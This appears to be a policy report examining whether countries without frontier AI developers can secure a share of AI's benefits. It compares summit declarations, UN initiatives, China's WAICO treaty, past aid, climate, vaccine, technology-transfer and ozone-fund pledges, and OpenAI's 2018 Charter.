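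Democracy is the wider protection, and AI could weaken it. Rulers now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once human labour no longer matters economically or militarily. The type shift problem is therefore worse than in ordinary politics, because voters may lose the means to replace a president who turns against sharing.

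MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the risk of autocracy with a deliberately simple model. Suppose any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the leading AI project into an autocracy. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four countries control it and all four leaders would have to agree, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. This assumes the four leaders' inclinations are unrelated, but authoritarian movements often spread across borders, so the true figure would be higher.

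They conclude that if the first project to build AI of human-level generality gained a large enough lead, giving power back to others "would be the project's choice". They therefore want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that relies on any of these arguments is allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, a strategy that *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must be the first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), keep control of it, and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three would be only about 51%. Even if all three happened, the paper argues, the middle power would have no recourse against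 anything the winner chose to do, including violating its sovereignty.

The paper assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who has power. Its predictions are less certain if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, but even then it expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

Leicht's forecast is similarly bleak but does not depend on a sudden victory. By default, he expects countries without a frontier developer to bear the disruption and get few of the gains. He expects the gap to widen because American developers can use their best models to build better ones, reinvest their revenue in more compute, and stop competitors from using the same tools.

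Leicht thinks Europeans might enjoy better and cheaper American products, much as the abundance argument predicts, and he does not expect them to become poor. But the United States could cut a European country off and do it far more harm than it could do in return. If America then wanted its land, a military base or a natural resource, the country could do little about it, even if it had received a generous share of the gains. Leicht doubts that it would still be sovereign in any meaningful sense.

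Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the case for siding with a superpower. A country that does so gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, which may suit a state with urgent security threats or little technical capacity. Chatham House calls the United Arab Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and location to win access to advanced models. Leicht thinks the Emirates were in no position to ask for much and had trouble even getting permission to import the chips. On either account, the Emirates bargained with money and energy that American companies wanted at the time. A country making the Vassal's Wager cannot assume it will still have something its patron wants after the patron has won.

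## Benefit-sharing language in AI summits and the United Nations

A middle power that does not want to rely on a superpower's goodwill can ask for a written promise. Since 2023, governments have signed many documents that mention sharing the benefits of AI, but none requires the United States, China or any AI company to provide a specified amount of money, computing power or access to models.

### The summit declarations

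The UK held the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and each summit ended in a joint declaration. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories to the Paris declaration. The New Delhi declaration began with 88 signatories, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91.

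| Summit | Who signed | Words about sharing | Duty, sum or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Signatories "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the US, UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada, but not China | A call for cooperation to "bridge AI and digital divides" | None |
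| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China and India, but not the US or UK | "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, China, the EU and the UK | AI's "benefits are shared by humanity" | None |

The New Delhi summit produced the strongest language and the widest support. The signatories wrote that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, which reprints the text. This sentence expresses a belief about when AI does the most good, but leaves open who should share, what they should share and how much, so nobody could show that a government had broken it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration*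 (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the signatories met, which contains the same sentence. Negotiators kept it in the last round, perhaps because it did not threaten to cost them money.

Governments sometimes refuse to sign summit declarations, which suggests that they think the wording matters. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, but their complaints were not about sharing benefits. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later.

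In June 2026 the United States gathered 34 other countries and signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership with them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the statement as agreement on a "pro-growth approach to AI". Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series in 2027.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Such resolutions are recommendations that members may ignore. The United States led the first, in March, which calls on members to help developing countries gain "inclusive and equitable access" to the benefits of digital technology and AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that it had more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building,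 which means developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI and to make its own. Each superpower supported the other's resolution. UN documents usually add that countries will transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owner free to refuse.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology. In it, member states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and submit them to the Assembly. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* gives the deadline as 25 September 2025 and marks the task as completed. The Secretary-General's duty was to write a report, and the governments that requested it did not commit to paying for any of the options.

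In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, delivered a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. It sets out ways to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", as Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* puts it. It suggested options including gifts from philanthropists, cheap loans, computing credits and shared regional centres. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026).

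The $3 billion target is also modest for recipients, at less than 50 cents for each of the nearly 7 billion people in developing countries. The fund did not exist five months later. In July, South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, was still calling for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The fund is also losing its main advocate. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026).

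The Compact also led to two new UN bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026. In its first report, the panel attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in their access to it. This is close to the distinction between sharing power and sharing benefits. But the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

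The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all member states. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Guterres asked the session for "locked-in access" for developing countries, which would address the risk of a provider cutting them off. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, records broad agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", in the words of UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but that agreement gives no country a right to capacity or access.

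The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Assembly has not authorised any later session. The offices behind these bodies are also not well funded. The UN's digital technology office, which helps to run both, has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary contributions, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*.

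*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But the United States, which has the most to share, is wary. That same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

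### China's pledges and its new organisation

China has made more specific offers. In its 2024 plan for AI capacity-building, it promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Xi (2026) went further in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, promising that over the next five years China would provide 5,000 places in training and seminars, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groups, and let 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

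Xi's promise of 5,000 training places over five years is easier to check than anything in the summit declarations, because other countries can count the places. It is also small, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. Xi gave no budget, and a place on a two-day seminar could presumably count the same as one on a year-long course.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more had signed by the end of July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 signatories, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. The list does not include the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India or any member of the European Union.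 In South-East Asia, where China found many partners, Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines did not sign, as the Hungarian site Ludovika notes.

The treaty has a clause on making AI technology more accessible, but most of its binding detail concerns how the organisation runs. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through it article by article:

- The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it.
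- Members pay annual dues, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union.
- A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting.
- A member can leave at a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues.

A poor member would therefore have a legal duty to pay something in, while China would have no duty to give that member any particular benefit. The voting rule helps recipients, because China has no veto and the other members could outvote it on the budget. But the organisation's listed functions, such as matching suppliers with buyers and sharing good practice, give the council no authority over Chinese models or chips.

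Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. Blablová also sees its appeal, since American rules on who may use frontier models have changed quickly and confusingly, which may make China look like the steadier partner. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees an opportunity for China to make developing countries depend on its technology. That motive would weaken if China won the competition for users.

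### What anyone has paid

Governments have published very little about the money spent under these texts, and some of the largest sums announced alongside them have little to do with sharing AI's benefits.

| Offer | Amount | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|
| UN global fund | $3 billion target | Not established by July 2026, so it had paid out nothing |
| Xi's five-year pledge | 5,000 training places and other help, with no sum of money | Delivery runs to 2031 |
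| American Pax Fund | Three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each | The State Department invited applications in July 2026 |
| Investment announced at the New Delhi summit | Over $250 billion | Investors will spend it on infrastructure in India |

The Pax Fund belongs to Pax Silica, an American partnership on the supply of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that its first project will track shipments, beginning with customs posts and ports in Panama. This may help Panama, but it mainly secures a supply chain that the United States needs. India's $250 billion in investment, a figure from its technology minister, is more than 80 times the target for the UN fund. It may bring India jobs and data centres, but investors expect a return, so it is closer to the market route than to a gift.

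None of the four offers gives a recipient a stated amount of compute.

### How binding the texts are

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its members, precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how much authority it gives a third party to interpret the rules, carry them out or settle disputes. An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another.

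| Text | Obligation | Precision about sharing | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | None | Low | None |
| Global Digital Compact | Low | Low | Low |
| Xi's July 2026 pledges | Low | Medium | None |
| WAICO treaty | High once in force | Low | Low to medium |

The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary, names no amounts and assigns nobody to check what happens. The Global Digital Compact rates a little higher because it gave the Secretary-General a task and set up bodies that report to the Assembly, but none of those bodies can rule that a state has shared too little. Xi's pledges are fairly precise, with numbers and a five-year period, but they are one leader's political promise, which other states cannot enforce.

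WAICO is the only treaty of the four, so its members will have legal duties. It has a council and a secretariat, but no court. Its articles are so imprecise that a member could obey all of them without sharing anything valuable.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, requires states to explore space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" but does not set out what any country should receive. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that poorer countries have nevertheless fallen behind in using space technology to develop their economies. They find a similar problem in global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research usually receive little of the resulting benefit. A government negotiating over AI should therefore care at least as much about the formula for payment as about whether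 the document is a treaty.

### The case for soft pledges

Voluntary declarations do have advantages. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, and it is hard to imagine either signing a document that entitled others to a share of its AI revenue. Such declarations can also create institutions quickly. Less than two years after the Global Digital Compact, the UN had a scientific panel and a working forum. Dennis and colleagues had suggested this forum as a possible venue for talks on larger bargains between AI leaders and recipients.

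Nonbinding language sometimes develops into binding law. The best recent example is the High Seas Treaty, which covers ocean life outside national waters, including genetic material that companies might turn into drugs. The General Assembly set up an informal working group in 2004, with no power to bind anyone. Negotiators agreed a treaty in 2023, and it became binding on 17 January 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. In the preamble, the parties call capacity-building and technology transfer "essential elements" of the treaty's aims. Later articles require developed members to pay into a fund every year, initially an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's ordinary budget. The AI texts contain no comparable duty with a set formula.

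The High Seas Treaty took 21 years, and AI talks that began in 2024 and moved at the same pace would finish in 2045. Agreement was probably easier because nobody had yet made a fortune from deep-sea genes, so no country was giving up much. AI companies, by contrast, already earn large revenues, and the countries that host them know they would be the ones sharing the gains. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it when it took effect, so even a promise written into a treaty may not bind the richest country that made it.

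### The case against

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Cheap talk can work well when everyone wants the same thing, such as a common technical standard or a date for the next meeting, but it works badly when the sender would gain by misleading the listener.

Suppose Canada thinks there is a 50% chance that a leading state sincerely intends to share the gains of AI. If that state would sign a declaration whether or not it was sincere, its signature leaves the chance at 50%. If it would always sign when sincere but only half the time when insincere, because the text might disadvantage it later, its signature raises the chance to 67%. The New Delhi Declaration seems much closer to the first case.

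Vague declarations can also use up a recipient's chances to bargain. In April 2025, Wiaterek and Snoeij proposed that India use its huge market and its role as host of the coming summit to demand AI deals that strengthened poorer countries. India obtained a widely signed declaration and a great deal of private investment for itself. This may have been the best result available, but it gave poorer countries no right to models or computing power.

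### Against a promiser with a decisive lead

The only penalty for breaking a soft pledge is embarrassment. In the earlier model, a promiser keeps sharing as long as the yearly cost is no more than *d* × *L*, where *L* is what it would lose each year by stopping. Suppose avoiding embarrassment is worth $1 billion a year to a dominant state and *d* is 0.95. The state would keep a promise costing up to $950 million a year. That would cover a $3 billion UN fund spread over five years ($600 million a year) or China's training places, but not a meaningful share of the income from transformative AI.

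A decisive lead in AI might protect a state less from embarrassment than from other penalties, but the state would need to have broken a specific commitment to be embarrassed. Under every summit declaration so far, a state could comply fully by announcing a few scholarships and saying that humanity was sharing the benefits.

These forums could be more useful as places for recipients to talk to one another. A group of middle powers and developing countries could use the Dialogue's New York session to agree on a minimum they all want, and on what they would jointly withhold, such as market access or help with export controls, from a leader that refused it. Such an agreement would raise *L* while they still have something to withhold. The General Assembly could also extend the Dialogue beyond 2027 over American objections, because no country has a veto there, but it could not make the United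 States attend.

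## How rich countries have kept earlier finance and technology pledges

The summit declarations on AI name no sums, so nobody can measure whether governments have kept their promises. Rich countries have made more specific promises to poorer ones before, on aid, climate finance, vaccines and technology. They fulfilled most of these late, in part or hardly at all. In one case, the countries with the technology stayed out of a treaty until its supporters removed the duty to share that technology. The clearest success was a fund to protect the ozone layer, which cost donors little and let recipients withhold their cooperation if the money stopped.

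### Aid: 0.7% of national income

In October 1970 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a target for official development assistance, the grants and cheap loans with which governments help poorer countries develop. Each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its national product by the middle of the decade. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the official figures. According to the OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*, most donors accepted the target at least as a long-term objective, but the United States, the largest economy, never made this promise and stated that it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables.

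In 2025 the 34 donors that the OECD tracks gave $174.3 billion in aid, or 0.26% of their combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Meeting the 0.7% target would have taken about $470 billion. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded it.

Total aid fell by 23.1% that year after inflation, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the fall. The UK cut its aid by 10.8%, Japan by 5.6%, and South Korea and Canada by 2.3% each. Donors made these cuts even though their economies grew by 1.7% that year. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of national income on a slightly different measure, and then to 0.21% by 2028. It also projects that bilateral aid to the poorest countries will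 fall faster than total aid.

These figures weaken the argument that those who get rich from AI will keep their promises to share because they can easily afford to. Donor countries are far richer than they were in 1970, but for decades their aid has stayed only a little above 0.3% of their income.

Britain reached the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, and two years later Parliament made the target a legal duty. But under the UK Parliament's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015), the only way to hold a minister to account for missing it is to require a statement explaining why, and a miss does not make anything the government does unlawful. The government cut aid to 0.5% of income in 2021, and in February 2025 it announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. In the required statement that July, the UK Parliament's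 *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), a minister reported that the government's fiscal tests for returning to 0.7% would not be met before the next election. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, asked whether this left the law meaningless.

The cuts also show how suddenly a recipient can lose support. *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), by ICAI, Britain's official aid watchdog, reports that within three years Britain will cut its programmes by as much as 80–90% in eleven countries, including Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi.

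The headline figures make donors look somewhat more generous than they are, because donors are allowed to count what they spend on refugees at home. This spending came to $23 billion in 2025, or 13% of all aid. *A day of statistics painting a bleak picture for the world's poorest* (2026), by Bond, a network of British charities, puts British aid at 0.43% of national income with this spending and 0.35% without it.

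### Climate finance: $100 billion a year

At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, developed countries agreed to "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt. Under the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), the money could come from public or private sources. No country was assigned a share, so nobody could say how much any one country owed.

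Developed countries missed the 2020 deadline for their pledge of $100 billion a year in climate finance. The OECD counted $83 billion that year. Donors first passed $100 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024), and have stayed above it since. The charity Oxfam puts the value of the same finance far lower.

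| Year | OECD count | Oxfam's estimate of its real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $20–25 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $33–45 billion |

Most of the gap comes from loans. The official count includes a loan at its full face value, although the borrower has to repay it. Oxfam counts only what the borrower saves compared with a loan at market rates, and reduces that figure if only part of the project concerns the climate. Suppose a government lends $100 million on terms that save the borrower $30 million, for a project that is half about climate. The official count could rise by up to $100 million, but Oxfam's would rise by $15 million. In 2024, $69 billion of the $106 billion in public money was loans, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*.

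Critics also complain that rich countries relabel existing aid as climate finance, which could mean keeping one promise to a recipient at the expense of another. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), written with the charity CARE, finds that climate spending took about a quarter of aid budgets, although the Copenhagen text called for "new and additional" funding. It also reports that Britain reclassified £1.7 billion of humanitarian and development work as climate finance.

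Neither the OECD nor Oxfam is a neutral source, since the OECD makes its count at the donors' request and Oxfam campaigns for more grants. Oxfam does not dispute the technical quality of the OECD's sums, only what they include, because governments never agreed on a definition of climate finance. The 2009 pledge allowed for private money and did not exclude loans, so the donors probably did meet its wording by reaching $100 billion, though late. But Oxfam's figure is a better guide to how much the donors gave up. The donors themselves accept the principle of counting only the gift portion of loans, as they have done in their headline aid figures since 2018.

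The climate finance also went mainly to middle-income countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

In November 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. This is three times the 2009 goal, but it is less clear who owes the money. The developed countries committed themselves to the 2009 goal, whereas the UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024) describes them only as "taking the lead" on the new one. It also lets governments count all the climate finance that flows from multilateral development banks such as the World Bank, and calls on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion a year. The first official progress report is due in 2028, when the donors' aid budgets will probably be even smaller.

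### Vaccines: two billion doses in 2021

The World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine alliance Gavi helped launch COVAX in April 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them fairly among countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By 30 December it had delivered about 910 million, a third of them that month, according to a provisional UNICEF count in Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). Later research puts the year's total at 957 million.

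The shortfall was worse in the first half of the year, when African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they expected from COVAX, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

Rich countries had ordered vaccines first. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that governments signed before regulators had approved most of the vaccines. The United States and the UK had nine each and Canada had eight. Manufacturers then gave these customers priority. Gavi's *COVAX key strategic issues* lists this among the causes of the shortage, along with export bans and technical delays. The most damaging ban came from India, which stopped COVAX's key supplier, the Serum Institute, from exporting. COVAX had to cut its target for the year to 930 million doses, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine*.

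With COVID-19 vaccines, the middle powers that would ask for a share of AI's gains were among the countries being asked to share. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024) lists South Korea, the United States, Japan, the UK and Canada as the high-income countries that bought the most vaccine. Each bought more than the whole African Union did. No binding agreement limited such purchases.

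*Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?* (Shao, 2024) defends the buyers. It points out that Covid-19 vaccines kept for only three to six months, so governments had little reason to hoard them. Ordering from several developers insured against failure when nobody knew which vaccines would work. This is a fair account of the motive, but the orders still made other countries wait longer.

Governments had also pledged to donate more than 1.5 billion vaccine doses to COVAX by the end of 2022, and had delivered 378 million by 21 December 2021, according to Devex's *A year in COVID-19 vaccine inequity*.

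COVAX still did a lot of good. Gavi (2022) reports that it exceeded its original aim of supplying poorer economies with enough vaccine for 20% of their people by the end of 2021. That is a total across many countries, and Pushkaran and colleagues find that fewer than half of African Union members reached 20% through COVAX. By the end of 2022, COVAX had delivered 1.9 billion doses to poorer countries, and Gavi credits it with averting 2.7 million deaths (Health Policy Watch, *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*).

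Most of the vaccines arrived, but a year late and after the worst of the shortage. A promise of access to AI could also be kept late. Whoever made it might share a model freely once they had a better one, and keep scarce computing power for themselves when others most needed it.

### Technology transfer under TRIPS

Promises to share technology have a weaker record than promises to share money. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, took effect in 1995 and requires members to protect foreign patents and copyrights. In return, under Article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives" for companies and institutions at home to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest states.

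The duty is legally binding, but it only requires governments to provide incentives, so a government that offers a tax break has complied even if no company uses it. The article sets no amount and does not define technology transfer.

Since 2003 developed members have had to report each year on what they do. Suerie Moon, a researcher on global health and trade, studied the reports from 1999 to 2007. Many governments reported irregularly. Fewer than a third of the programmes they listed were aimed specifically at the least developed countries, and some of those involved no transfer of technology. Developed countries can reply that private companies own most of the technology, and that training should count because a country needs trained people before it can use advanced equipment. Both points are reasonable, but a donor could use them to count almost any aid project.

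A least developed country could in principle bring a WTO case over Article 66.2, but none has. Even if Malawi won against the United States, its remedy would be to raise tariffs on American goods or suspend similar concessions, which would hardly affect American exporters. Least developed countries have done better by delaying their own side of the bargain. WTO members have repeatedly extended these countries' exemption from most TRIPS rules, currently until 2034.

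### The seabed treaty: a binding duty that disappeared

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contained a much stronger duty, which was to share technology for mining the deep seabed. Part XI covers the deep seabed outside national waters, where lumps of rock contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The duty went through six stages.

1. **The bargain.** In 1982 negotiators agreed that these minerals were the "common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine would propose two areas of equal estimated value, and a new International Seabed Authority would keep one of them. The Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, could mine that area for the benefit of all countries, or a developing country could do so.

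2. **The duty.** The Enterprise would have a site but no machines. So every mining contract had to oblige the contractor to supply the Enterprise with the technology it used, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

3. **The refusal.** The Reagan administration would not sign, and named compulsory technology transfer among its objections. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Japan, France and Canada signed but did not ratify. Several industrial countries passed laws that let their companies explore the seabed outside the treaty and agreed to respect one another's sites.

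4. **The deadlock.** The convention needed 60 ratifications. It got the last of them in November 1993, almost all from developing countries, and was due to take effect a year later without most of the states that had the money and the machines.

5. **The rewriting.** The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990 to bring the industrial countries in. They led to an agreement in July 1994 under which the article on compulsory transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or form joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask contractors and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also ended the duty of member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

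6. **The result.** Germany, Japan, South Korea, France and the UK joined within about three years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it.

All this happened before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, so the duty never led to any transfer of technology. Strictly speaking, no country broke a promise, because the countries that held most of the technology had never accepted the duty, and the countries that would have received the technology agreed to drop the duty.

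Giving up mandatory technology transfer may have been sensible. A treaty without the industrial countries would have delivered no technology either, and developing countries kept the reserved sites and a claim to a share of mining revenue. Opinion had also moved towards free markets since the 1970s, and seabed mining looked less profitable. But the industrial countries could wait, because they had a way to mine without the treaty. A treaty that required the leading AI states to hand over model weights would have the same problem, however many other countries signed it.

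### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The best counterexample is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries wanted these chemicals for refrigerators and other goods. China and India would not join unless somebody paid for the alternatives, which rich countries agreed to do in London in 1990.

Donor countries owe the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. If a factory would cost $5 million with the old chemicals and $7 million with the substitutes, the fund can pay the extra $2 million. Governments set a budget every three years and divide it largely by the scale they use for UN dues, so each donor knows its share. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves the spending, and any vote requires a majority in each group.

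The budget was $240 million for the first three years and $965 million for 2024–26. By 2023 donors had paid more than $4 billion, well over 90% of what they had pledged. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals, by their 2010 deadline. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

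The recipients had leverage. The treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the money and technology they receive. A country that could not comply because the support had failed could notify the other members, who would have to consider its case before starting proceedings against it. Donors also had their own reasons to keep paying. Their chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and if the payments had stopped, donors could have expected more CFCs in the atmosphere and more skin cancer at home.

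Air samples provided a check that no government controlled. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

The donors did not want to repeat the arrangement, so they accepted the fund with a clause stating that it was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental issues.

### Which features went with delivery

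The four tests for a promise concern what exactly the promiser owes, who can check that it delivers, what it would lose by breaking the promise, and whether it would still face that loss as its lead grew. The table covers the first three.

| Pledge | What each promiser owed | Who checks | Loss from a breach | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | "Best efforts" to give 0.7% of income | The OECD | Reputation | 4 of 34 donors above 0.7% in 2025 |
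| Climate finance | No individual share | The OECD, with Oxfam's rival count | Reputation and goodwill in climate talks | Reached two years late on the OECD's count |
| COVAX | Only the money or doses it had pledged | UNICEF and others | Reputation | Under half the 2021 target |
| TRIPS 66.2 | Unspecified incentives | Donors report on themselves | A WTO case in theory | Few programmes that fit the purpose |
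| Seabed technology | Supply on fair commercial terms | The Seabed Authority | The mining contract | None, because the duty was removed |
| Montreal fund | An assessed share of an agreed budget | A joint committee and air samples | Recipients' cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals | Nearly all paid |

Independent counting helps, but it doesn't ensure that donors keep their pledges. Aid has an exact target and half a century of careful statistics, and most donors still miss the target. Counting may have done more for climate finance, where the OECD's yearly total made the shortfall embarrassing, but donors could raise that total by lending more. Recipients of AI benefits should expect whoever made the promise to deliver whatever counts toward the target, so the rules for counting a dollar or an hour of computing matter as much as the target itself.

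Legally binding pledges were also no more likely to be kept. The British aid law, TRIPS and the seabed convention all created legal duties, but the first two carried no penalty that mattered to the countries that made the promises.

The Montreal fund had good accounting, assessed contributions and a strong shared interest behind it. Assessed contributions are the easiest of these to copy, but the UN's proposed AI fund relies on voluntary money. The shared interest probably mattered more. Countries can refuse to pay assessed contributions, as several have done with their UN dues, but a donor that refused to pay the Montreal fund would have damaged the ozone layer that it also depended on.

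The fund was also cheap. Its current budget is about $320 million a year, while meeting the 0.7% target would cost donors well over a thousand times as much. In the model of promise-keeping, a small penalty *L* is enough to sustain a promise with a small yearly cost *s*. The Montreal donors may have paid mainly because the bill was small.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. They are also well-known cases, not a random sample, and the promises differ so much that "delivery" means something different in each. A large promise that is mostly broken can be worth more than a small one kept in full. The aid donors gave $174.3 billion in a terrible year, far more than the Montreal fund has paid out in its history. A recipient would be right to accept such a promise, provided it did not borrow or plan as if the full sum would arrive.

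All of the countries that made these pledges were under some pressure. They needed votes at the UN, export markets, and other countries' help with the climate and the ozone layer, yet they still often fell short. The seabed case comes closest to the fourth test because the holders of the technology could get most of what they wanted without the recipients' consent. They waited twelve years, until the recipients conceded.

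## Developers' charters and corporate structures

Courts have power over companies, whereas a poor country cannot sue a rich one for cutting its aid. A developer that wrote a promise to share its gains into its legal documents might therefore find that promise harder to break than a government would. OpenAI is the best test of this. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and it has since changed its financial structure twice and published a new set of principles.

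### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI's Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Three of its promises matter to a country hoping for a share of the gains.

Under the heading "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It did not specify a sum of money or a recipient.

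It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty, like a trustee's, to put someone else's interests first. Company directors normally owe theirs to the company and its shareholders.

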